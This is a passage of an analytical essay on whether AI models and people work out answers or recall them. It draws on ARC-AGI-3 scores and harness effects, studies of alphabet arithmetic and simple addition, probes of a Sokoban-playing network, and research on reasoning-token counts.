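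The foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its published evidence is a line in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that received the puzzles as arrays of digits. The model described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colors ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the benchmark. Its training evidently included ARC data, but the color code is public, so the line doesn't show that the model was trained on millions of similar puzzles.

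Scores on these puzzles rose fast. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

The foundation therefore published far less of ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The private games are also harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

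### The program-length check

The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solution programs combined.

Suppose two games each take a 200-line program to solve. If a single 200-line program could solve both, they would be near-copies. If the separate programs shared 150 lines, a joint program would need about 250 lines. That is only 37.5 percent fewer than the 400 lines in the two separate programs, so the games would pass.

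Comparing solutions is better than comparing the games' code, as Verma and colleagues did, but the threshold is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each of them alone. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, the joint program must be at least as long as the longer one, and therefore at least half their combined length. It can equal half only if the two programs are equally long and one program of that length solves both games. People rarely write the shortest possible program, so the check may catch more pairs in practice. In principle, though, it excludes only near-duplicates, and a player could still transfer a lot from one approved game to another.

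The foundation describes this check only for pairs of its own games. The designers seem to have used their own judgment to decide whether a game was too close to an existing video game.

### From 0.5 to 100 percent

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. Less than eight months later, a model scored 100 percent. The table combines the foundation's results with standard-harness scores, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported after the foundation announced its results for the year on 4 December.

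| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness is the software around a model that decides what it sees, remembers and can do. In the standard harness, a model takes into its next turn only the notes it chooses to write. In the other official harness, the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, and long histories are summaries instead of fragments. (GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort. At the same setting, they are 62.7 and 98.6 percent.)

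OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts of it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

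OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use.

Harnesses built for the benchmark can greatly raise scores. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough, and that a harness that works on some games may not help on others.

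*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside that program. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness scored about 99 percent on the public games. Both models were the publicly available versions, and Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5 percent on the semi-private games in the official test.

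These two figures aren't directly comparable. The public games are easier, and Zeng and colleagues ran a second model on any game where the first scored below 80 and kept the better result. Their harness also supplies a method. Like a strong hint in the car wash question, this gives the model part of what it was supposed to work out itself. Still, the models could evidently write down rules and plan with them when something prompted them to, so their scores near zero were poor evidence that they lacked the ability.

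A score on the public games can also come from pure replay. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 by repeating moves that people had recorded.

### Taking new games for old ones

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines what was going wrong when scores were still close to zero, at 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. The researchers wrote down the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 runs, and checked the findings by hand.

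Both models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Breakout, Sokoban, Frogger and Pong, and acted accordingly. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and scored zero. In another game, it looked for falling sand.

Noticing a resemblance is compatible with inference. A person might also wonder whether a new game works like Tetris, try a move and drop the idea. But the models kept choosing moves based on the resemblance. Like the advice to walk to the car wash, those moves would have made sense in the familiar case, so they are good evidence of retrieval.

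Other failures had less to do with familiar games. In a game about copying a picture with paint, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one key turns a container and by its sixth that another pours or dips paint. It never combined the two actions to reproduce the target. It had part of an action model but did not connect the actions to the goal, rather like the small model in Belcamino and colleagues' study, which made legal moves but no progress.

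In a third game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets. Finishing a level is therefore weak evidence that the player has understood it, which also affects how to interpret high scores.

Some of this confusion may have come from the harness. GPT-5.5 noticed that one game mirrored its movements, but it kept returning to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of building on that discovery. A model that can't recall why it rejected a theory is quite likely to try it again. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's behavior less well, because that model tended to settle on one wrong theory and stay with it. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is also a little indirect, because the model returned no reasoning in the normal test and the researchers had to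 use a special mode that encouraged it to explain itself.

### Astra's notes

GPT-6 Astra wrote a different kind of note. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in one game it wrote its plan for changing two colored mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other notes recorded which square to click for each effect, or the turn number and where the player was, what it carried and which way it faced. Together, the notes describe a state, the effects of actions and a plan.

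With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median favors people because it includes only those who finished the level, and many of the weaker players had dropped out by the later levels. But the comparison also puts people at a disadvantage, because they earned five dollars for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, so trying a key was often easier for them than thinking about it.

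The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that let the model write and run code. In a maze with guards, Astra began with a program that found routes. It then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. When a program like this chooses the moves, the system is literally searching over an action model, and Astra wrote that model during the game. This is the most direct evidence of means-end inference in the ARC-AGI-3 results, but it applies to Astra together with its tools, and Astra had no such tools when it scored 99.9 percent.

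### Better memory, similar games or new inference

The harness explains only part of the rise. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning. A similar gain on the semi-private games would have raised its score from 7.8 to about 22 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent without that help. The standard harness had also changed slightly since March, when its prompt did not yet explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. The foundation had added that invitation by the time it tested Opus 4.8, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* shows, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol later.

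Training on similar games is harder to exclude. ARC Prize has said that the games "can't be memorized" because it keeps a hidden set. That rules out replay of whole solutions, as long as the hidden games haven't leaked. (The foundation concedes a small risk for the semi-private set, since every test sends those games to a company's servers.) It doesn't rule out training on similar games, which the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. A company could have generated many such games, since the format has been public since 2025 and the software can run more than a thousand frames a second.

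The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and says its official leaderboard should discount it, but it can't inspect what a model trained on. It doesn't address the question in its analysis of Astra, and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI prepared Astra in this way. Specialized systems can do well on hidden games, however. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition for systems built to play ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56 percent. In a small preview contest in 2025, the same team had scored 12.58 percent with a network that mainly learned which actions would change the picture, and so played without much of a plan.

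Astra's notes are evidence for inference, because a policy that maps each picture to a key would not need them. But a model could write good notes without using them to choose its moves, just as a person may act for reasons other than the ones she states.

In the standard harness, an experimenter could test whether a model plans from its notes, because the notes are ordinary text. The experimenter could swap two entries between turns, so that the square that rotates a part is listed as the one that shortens it, and edit the record of earlier moves to match. A model that plans from its notes should click the wrong square, see the unexpected result and correct the entry, while a model that doesn't use them would click the right square. Outsiders can't run this test with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scores higher, because the reasoning it preserves is hidden from them.

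The order in which a model learns and acts is also informative. For each game, the foundation estimates the fewest actions that someone who already knew the rules would need, and records the fewest anyone needed on a first attempt. The difference is roughly the number of actions needed to discover the rules. If a model uses a new mechanic correctly before seeing any evidence of how it works, it must have guessed the rule or already known it. A low action count alone doesn't distinguish guessing or prior knowledge from fast learning.

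Designers could make such guesses fail by making two versions of each game that look identical but differ in one arbitrary rule. Stepping on a striped tile might open a gate in one version, but in the other it might close the gate for good unless the player has first moved a block. A player who relied on a rule from earlier games would do well in one version and badly in the other. A player who learned the rule would need a few actions to test it in each version, and would then take a different route in each.

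The foundation could find out how much the harness mattered by running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 55 games with their reasoning preserved. If Opus 4.6 still scored close to zero, poor memory wasn't its main problem. Researchers could also train a policy on thousands of similar games, give it no search, and test it on the private games to find out how much such practice can achieve.

Even a model that mastered both versions of every game might not be planning in the full sense. Like one of Akam and colleagues' simulated agents, it could identify its situation, such as a game in which striped tiles close gates, and then apply a stored strategy for it. Later levels make this less likely because they combine several mechanics that the player has only just learned. The most useful score would therefore cover only those levels, in games where a policy trained on lookalikes fails.

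## Response times when counting turns into remembering

ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions but not the time spent thinking before each one. Thinking time can also be evidence of whether someone worked out an answer or recalled it, since it should grow with the number of steps only when they work it out. Psychologists have tested this idea closely with arithmetic, where they know how many steps each problem needs.

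In alphabet arithmetic, people judge whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" are true. Most beginners count: one step from A leads to B, and a second leads to C. If every step takes equally long, the response time is:

time = a + b × n

Here *n* is the number of steps, *b* is the time per step, and *a* is the time for everything else, such as reading the statement and pressing a key. For beginners, *a* is about 1,000 milliseconds and *b* is 400 to 500. At 450 milliseconds per step, "A + 2 = C" takes 1.9 seconds and "A + 5 = F" takes 3.25. Someone who remembers that A + 5 is F takes no steps, so *b* should be zero. Psychologists call *b* the slope because it is the steepness of the line when they plot time against steps.

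The task lets researchers watch the same people work out answers at first and later, it seems, remember them. But it involves no plans, so it can't show whether anyone uses means-end inference.

### Twelve sessions of practice

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes an experiment in which Logan and Klapp had eight people each practice adding 2, 3, 4 and 5 to ten letters, either A to J or K to T. Each problem appeared in two statements, one with the right answer and one with an answer one letter off, which made 80 statements per person. People saw each statement six times per session for 12 sessions, or 72 times in all.

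In the first session, each extra step added 486 milliseconds to the response time. By the twelfth, it added only 45. The people who had practiced with the letters A to J then switched to K to T, and the others did the reverse. With the new letters, each extra step added about 400 milliseconds.

The return of the slope in this last session suggests that people had learned the answers to particular problems. The flat line alone would be hard to interpret, because 12 sessions of counting might simply have made people very fast at it. But fast counters should also count quickly through new letters.

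Counting might still have become faster only along the practiced stretch of the alphabet, because going from C to D thousands of times need not help anyone go from M to N. A stricter control therefore pairs the practiced letters with new numbers. Logan and Klapp did this in another experiment, and the slope was steep there too.

Logan found similar results in a task without counting, in which people judged whether four-letter strings were English words. Over 16 repetitions, they became much faster with repeated strings but only slightly faster with new ones.

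### A race between counting and memory

Logan proposes that people store a separate memory each time they attend to a problem. When the problem comes up again, they start counting while the stored memories start coming to mind, and whichever process finishes first gives the answer. Counting gets no faster with practice, but each repetition adds another memory, so it becomes more likely that one of them will come to mind before the count is finished.

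A simplified example shows how this flattens the line. Suppose counting takes 1,000 milliseconds plus 450 for each step. Each stored memory has a 10 percent chance of supplying the answer after 1,200 milliseconds, and otherwise arrives too late to matter. After *N* earlier encounters with a problem, memory supplies the answer first with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ.

| Earlier encounters | Memory wins | Average time for A + 2 | Average time for A + 5 | Slope per step |
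|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,900 ms | 3,250 ms | 450 ms |
| 6 | 47% | 1,572 ms | 2,289 ms | 239 ms |
| 24 | 92% | 1,256 ms | 1,364 ms | 36 ms |
| 72 | Over 99.9% | 1,200 ms | 1,201 ms | Almost 0 |

The average slope shrinks in proportion to the share of trials answered by counting, although each count takes as long as before. After six encounters, this person counts on about half the trials and remembers the answer on the rest. Her average slope of 239 milliseconds therefore doesn't describe how she reached any single answer.

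In Logan's full account, retrieval times vary continuously, so responses keep getting a little faster as memories accumulate. He simulated the race between counting and retrieval with various speeds for each, and by the 32nd presentation retrieval finished first 84 percent of the time on average.

Another of his experiments tested whether people store each encounter separately. Some people alternated between judging whether a string was a word and judging whether it was pronounceable. They gained less speed from repetition than people who always judged whether it was a word, but they were just as good at estimating how often each string had appeared. They had evidently stored the encounters even though these did little to speed up their answers. Slow responses are therefore weak evidence that an agent has nothing relevant in memory.

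There is more evidence for the shift from counting to memory than for the details of Logan's race theory. In Logan's data, response times for adding 5 dropped abruptly after about 24 presentations, which the race doesn't predict. Several people said they had deliberately memorized these problems because they were the hardest. The psychologist Timothy Rickard later found a complete shift to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem, but the overall pattern of improvement didn't fit Logan's theory.

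### The problems that flattened the line

Memorizing the hardest problems also flattens the slope. If people answer +5 problems from memory and count for the rest, the right-hand end of the line drops. Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues point out in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval* that without the +5 problems, the final slope in Logan and Klapp's experiment was about 125 milliseconds per letter instead of 45. Logan and Klapp had ruled out counting partly because 45 milliseconds per letter is too fast. But people can recite the alphabet at 115 to 125 milliseconds per letter, so the corrected slope is compatible with counting.

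Thevenot and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 students and 25 sessions:

| Session | Slope, all problems | Slope without +5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 472 ms | 536 ms |
| 12 | 163 ms | 286 ms |
| 25 | 108 ms | 217 ms |

From the sixth session onward, the students' average response time dipped at 5, so they added 5 faster than 4. In a second experiment, where the largest number to add was 6, the dip moved to the +6 problems. This fits the idea that some people memorize the problems that take longest to count. Six of the 19 students in the first experiment never showed a dip, and their times still rose by 265 milliseconds per step at the end.

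Thevenot and colleagues conclude that practice makes counting faster instead of replacing it. The averages don't establish this. Since 217 is about 40 percent of 536, the students may have been counting more than twice as fast as before, or counting at the old speed on 40 percent of trials and remembering on the rest. Thevenot and colleagues accept that people may mix the two methods. The individual times could help separate these explanations. A student who mixes methods should give some fast answers and some slow ones to the same problem, while one who has become a faster counter should give mostly intermediate ones. The experiment also didn't switch the students to new letters, the control that made Logan and Klapp's result persuasive.

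False statements offer another way to detect counting. Someone who checks "A + 4 = C" by counting reaches C after two steps and can stop there, while someone who remembers that A + 4 is E can't use this shortcut. Zbrodoff found that people rejected such statements especially fast at the start of training but not at the end, and took this as a sign that they had switched to memory. However, people rejected answers one letter too early no faster than they accepted correct ones, even though stopping early should have saved a step there too. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) have since questioned the effect in *Automatization through Practice*.

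### Do adults count to add 3 and 2?

Psychologists have a similar dispute about ordinary addition. In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that young children took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, as if they started from the larger number and counted up. For adults, the figure was only 20 milliseconds. Groen and Parkman thought this was too fast for counting, so they proposed that adults usually remember the answer but have to count in about 5 percent of trials. If counting takes about 400 milliseconds per unit, this would produce the 20-millisecond average.

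In *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) argue that adults may really count that fast. They analyzed the times of 91 students who added numbers from 1 to 4. On average, 3 + 1 took 687 milliseconds, 3 + 2 took 709 and 3 + 4 took 752. Doubles such as 4 + 4 were faster than other sums, and most researchers agree that people remember those. For the other sums, Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest that people move quickly along a mental number line without noticing.

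They also cite an experiment in which adults added faster when the plus sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers. People can't recall the answer to a sum before they see the numbers, but the sign could prompt them to start a counting procedure. Showing the multiplication sign early didn't speed up multiplication, which would make sense if people remember their times tables.

Supporters of retrieval accept that times rise with the size of the numbers, but they attribute the rise to memory rather than counting. School textbooks contain small sums more often than large ones, so people may remember the small ones better. Children also make more mistakes when they count out large sums, and those wrong answers may later interfere with recalling the right one. Either effect would make adults slower on large sums even if they never count.

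Larger numbers should help decide between these explanations. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue that the rise stops when one of the numbers is greater than 4, at least for sums up to 10. They propose that fast counting works only with numbers small enough to hold in mind at once. A theory based on competing memories, they argue, would predict a rise for the larger numbers too. Their critics see no clear break at 4 after excluding sums of 9 and 10, which they think are unusually easy to remember. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that there is no good reason to exclude those sums.

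The strongest evidence for retrieval comes from a control like Logan and Klapp's. If people solve 4 + 3 by counting up from 4, they pass through the answers to 4 + 1 and 4 + 2, so practicing 4 + 3 should speed up those sums too. In alphabet arithmetic, where people do count, practicing B + 3 speeds up B + 2 and B + 1. But when Yalin Chen and a colleague tested ordinary addition in three experiments with 108 people, practice helped only when exactly the same sum was repeated. Supporters of fast counting could answer that adults have counted from 4 to 7 so often that a little more practice makes no difference. That is possible, but they would then have to explain why repeating a sum still helped, perhaps by saying that people remembered the answer they had just given.

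Researchers still disagree about whether counting or retrieval better explains response times in simple addition. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 children and found that times for sums other than doubles still rose with problem size in sixth grade. They argue that this fits retrieval better, because the counting theory predicts different patterns for very small sums and slightly larger ones. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) combines the two theories in a program that uses either counting or memory, depending on which has the shorter expected time. When tested against data from alphabet arithmetic, the program reproduced the finding that people memorize larger problems first. It also reproduced the finding that people who trained on every second letter relied more on memory than people who trained on neighboring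 letters, probably because they had less practice at going from one letter to the next. At the end of learning, the model still uses both counting and memory.

### Flat lines without retrieval, slopes without inference

If each counting step takes 20 milliseconds, adding 4 takes only 60 milliseconds longer than adding 1. Some of the experiments behind the older view of adult addition had 12 to 20 participants, and a study of that size could easily miss such a difference or misjudge how response time changes with the number added. Response times that barely rise as that number grows may therefore come from very fast counting.

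A shortcut can also make the line flat. In Logan and Klapp's task, people who trained on A to J saw P as an answer only in false statements. They could reject "J + 5 = P" as soon as they noticed the P, without counting or remembering what J + 5 is. This would be a small policy, like the rule of putting every block on the table, and would work just as quickly for any other problem with P as its answer.

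Response times that rise with the number of steps don't prove that someone is working anything out. Reciting the alphabet from memory takes longer the further one goes, and someone who finds a line of a song by singing the ones before it takes longer to reach later lines. Even the counting in alphabet arithmetic consists largely of recalling which letter comes next. Likewise, an agent that recalls a whole plan and runs through it before acting will take longer with eight steps than with four.

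To separate retrieval from search in a planning task, an experimenter could keep the length of the plan fixed and vary the number of options at each step. A four-step plan has 16 possible sequences with two options per step and 81 with three. An agent that checked every sequence would take about five times as long with three options, while one that retrieved a stored plan would take no longer. The increase for a searching agent would probably be smaller in practice, because a good planner rejects many options early. Extra options could also slow down an agent that retrieves, by making the situation harder to recognize.

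As in alphabet arithmetic, the experimenter should compare practiced tasks with new ones. The time before the first move should then depend on the number of alternatives in these ways (for a language model, the experimenter could count reasoning tokens instead):

| How the agent chooses | Practiced tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Searches every time | Rises with alternatives | Rises with alternatives |
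| Recalls stored plans, and searches if it has none | Flat | Rises with alternatives |
| Follows a compact policy | Flat | Flat |

The middle row shows the pattern Logan and Klapp found with letters. An agent that fits the bottom row could solve every new task correctly, and its flat response times would be the only sign in this test that it wasn't searching.

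## Thinking time in Sokoban agents and language models

Extra time to think before acting should often help an agent that works out its plan, but it doesn't help one that maps each situation directly to an action. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) relied on this difference in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, where they proposed to identify planning by an agent's behavior, regardless of how the agent is built. By their criteria, an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra time.

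Their main test was Sokoban, a game in which the player walks around a small grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent was a neural network that learned from rewards alone, without being given the rules or a search procedure. It had three layers, each with some memory for every square of the grid, and it ran through all three layers three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of new levels. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.

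Neither result is strong evidence of planning. A compact policy like the courier's could also solve new levels, and a network whose structure suits the game may learn such a policy from few examples.

To test whether extra thinking time helped, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept running. This raised the agent's success by about 5 percent on medium-difficulty levels, which a simpler network with no memory from one move to the next had failed ten times. A plainer network with memory gained nothing from the same delay.

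A policy that reacts immediately to its input can't explain the gain, but slow recall might. Someone who can't think of a name may remember it ten seconds later without having inferred anything. The idle steps might also just have given the network time to process the board.

### Inside the Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that behavior alone had not ruled out such explanations. They therefore trained probes, simple programs that each read one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a plan, which became more accurate while the agent stood still.

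Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan in 200 levels they had built with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as places the agent would never step, and the first square of the long route as its next destination. The agent then solved the level by the long route 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar strength had this effect only about 30 percent of the time.

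The agent therefore has a plan and acts on it, but the same would be true of an agent that had recalled its plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They could read the agent's box moves about 50 steps in advance, but they found no sign that it generated several plans and compared their values, a conclusion they reported with low confidence.

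The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five moves. The agent's plan improved faster during the circles than at similar points in other games, and giving it six idle steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to give itself more time to plan. Someone who saw only its moves could easily have mistaken the circles for clumsiness.

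A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traces how the network builds its plan. Some of its units represent moves such as "a box on this square goes right". The connections between them extend a path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, according to where each push would take the box. A wall produces a negative signal that travels back along the path and erases it, which lets another route emerge. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker, and shorter routes usually win because they connect first.

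The network thus contains part of an action model and uses it to choose between alternatives, which is close to search. The extra-time test had given evidence of this, but only studies of the network's internals ruled out slow recall. The ability is also narrow, because the effects of a push are built into the network's connections. The network would probably need new training if the player could also pull boxes.

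### Why hard problems should take more tokens

A language model also does a fixed amount of work at a time, passing every token through the same number of layers whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard problem. A longer text adds some work because the model attends to more earlier tokens, but it doesn't add layers. When each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in a single token. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

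Suppose a model can complete at most four dependent steps per token. A problem that takes 40 such steps then needs at least 10 tokens, and one that takes 400 needs at least 100. If the model solves problems step by step, harder ones should take more reasoning tokens, much as someone who adds by counting takes longer to add 5 than to add 2.

This is a lower limit. A model may spend 50 tokens on one easy step or keep checking an answer it already has, so long reasoning doesn't show that the problem required it.

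### Renamed tasks and effort settings

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the planning tasks with random strings for names than on the same tasks with ordinary names. The model may have recalled less of its plan and worked out more of it when the names were unfamiliar. Or it may have planned in the same way both times and spent the extra tokens keeping track of what the strings meant. Random strings also usually break into more tokens than ordinary words, so even restating the task takes more tokens.

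Effort settings offer something closer to the idle steps in Sokoban, because the experimenter can allow more or less thinking on the same task. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six settings on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost of that run | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
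| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the score rises steadily from low effort to maximum, as we would expect if the model used the time to work things out. But the model did twice as well with reasoning off as at low effort, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. With reasoning off, the model could still write notes and carry them into the next turn, so it may have reasoned there. At low effort, it may have done some of its thinking in private reasoning, which this harness discards.

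The run at maximum effort cost the least, perhaps because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves. The effort setting is therefore a poor measure of how much the model computed over a whole game.

In the Provider Adapter, the setting made almost no difference. Astra scored 96.7 percent with reasoning off. There should have been no private reasoning to preserve in that case, so the better handling of the game's history probably accounts for most of the improvement over 35.2 percent. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for extra thinking to help, so an experimenter who used only this harness might wrongly conclude that Astra doesn't benefit from thinking.

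More planning can even make an agent worse. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning When to Plan* that Llama-3.3-70B did best in two game worlds when it planned every few steps, and worse when it never planned or planned before every action. They suggest that an agent that replans too often keeps switching goals and retracing its steps. So an agent that gains nothing from extra planning may still be using its plans.

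### Effort that falls on the hardest puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) increased the difficulty of four puzzles step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

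The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. They used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, until near the size at which they stopped finding solutions. They then used fewer, although they were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that there is a limit to how far these models can scale up their reasoning.

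Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment:

- Long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks would take some 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 available. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
- Impossible puzzles. In the river-crossing task, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With room for three in the boat, six or more pairs can't cross. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule: a boat for *k* people can carry at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, unless *k* is at least 4.
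- Length is not difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to find, however many there are. The stacking task has shorter solutions but more options at each step, and the prompt asked for the fewest possible moves.

When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could recall it.

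In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They replied that length can't explain the failures, because with eight disks the first mistake came around move 40 of 255, and models also failed a crossing with three pairs that takes only 11 moves. This is a good answer on accuracy but a weaker one on the falling token counts, since a model might cut its reasoning short when a problem calls for a very long answer, well before it reaches any limit.

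Neither half of the curve is much evidence about inference. As the easier puzzles grow, even a model reciting a known method would use more tokens, because it has more moves to write. On the hardest puzzles, a model that had been searching might give up, as a person might, and use fewer tokens. The models also failed at about the same size when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles. So carrying out a long series of moves without error seems to have been a large part of the problem, and finding the plan a smaller part.

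Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because larger crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They acknowledge that nobody can say how hard a puzzle is for a model without knowing the model's training data.

The fall in effort isn't universal either. *OckBench* (2025) compared nine OpenAI reasoning settings and found that token use generally rose as problems got harder, and often stayed high on problems the models rarely solved. But it measured difficulty by how often models succeed, and models may fail a problem because it requires many steps or because it is unfamiliar.

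### Reasoning length in familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a model from scratch so that they would know what it had seen. Their 500,000 training mazes came from a single generator, and each included a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. The model learned to write such a record before giving its path. The number of operations A* needs to solve a maze gave them an exact measure of its difficulty.

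The model solved 80 percent of new mazes from the same generator, and its records were longer when A* needed more operations. This relationship disappeared on mazes from some other generators. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids without walls, and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues attribute the earlier relationship to "approximate recall" of the training mazes.

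This is good evidence that reasoning can look like search, and even have the right length, without being a search that works elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the model tested had only about 380 million parameters and learned by copying records, while reasoning models also learn from whether their answers are correct. In addition, most of its attempts on the open grids failed, and the length of a failed attempt is weak evidence of how a model finds the plans that work.

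### Token counts and human response times

Another way to interpret token counts is to compare them with how long people take. Hu and Wang (2026) describe the main result and the debate about it in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. De Varda and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 seven kinds of reasoning task that people had also done. Within a task, problems that took people longer tended to take the model more tokens, with an average correlation of 0.57. The correlation between average human time and average token count across the seven tasks was 0.97.

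In one critique, Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that it wrote long reasoning even for 2 + 2. They suspected that it had learned to be wordy. In another, Dujmović argued that two systems can behave similarly but work differently, as a bird and a car do.

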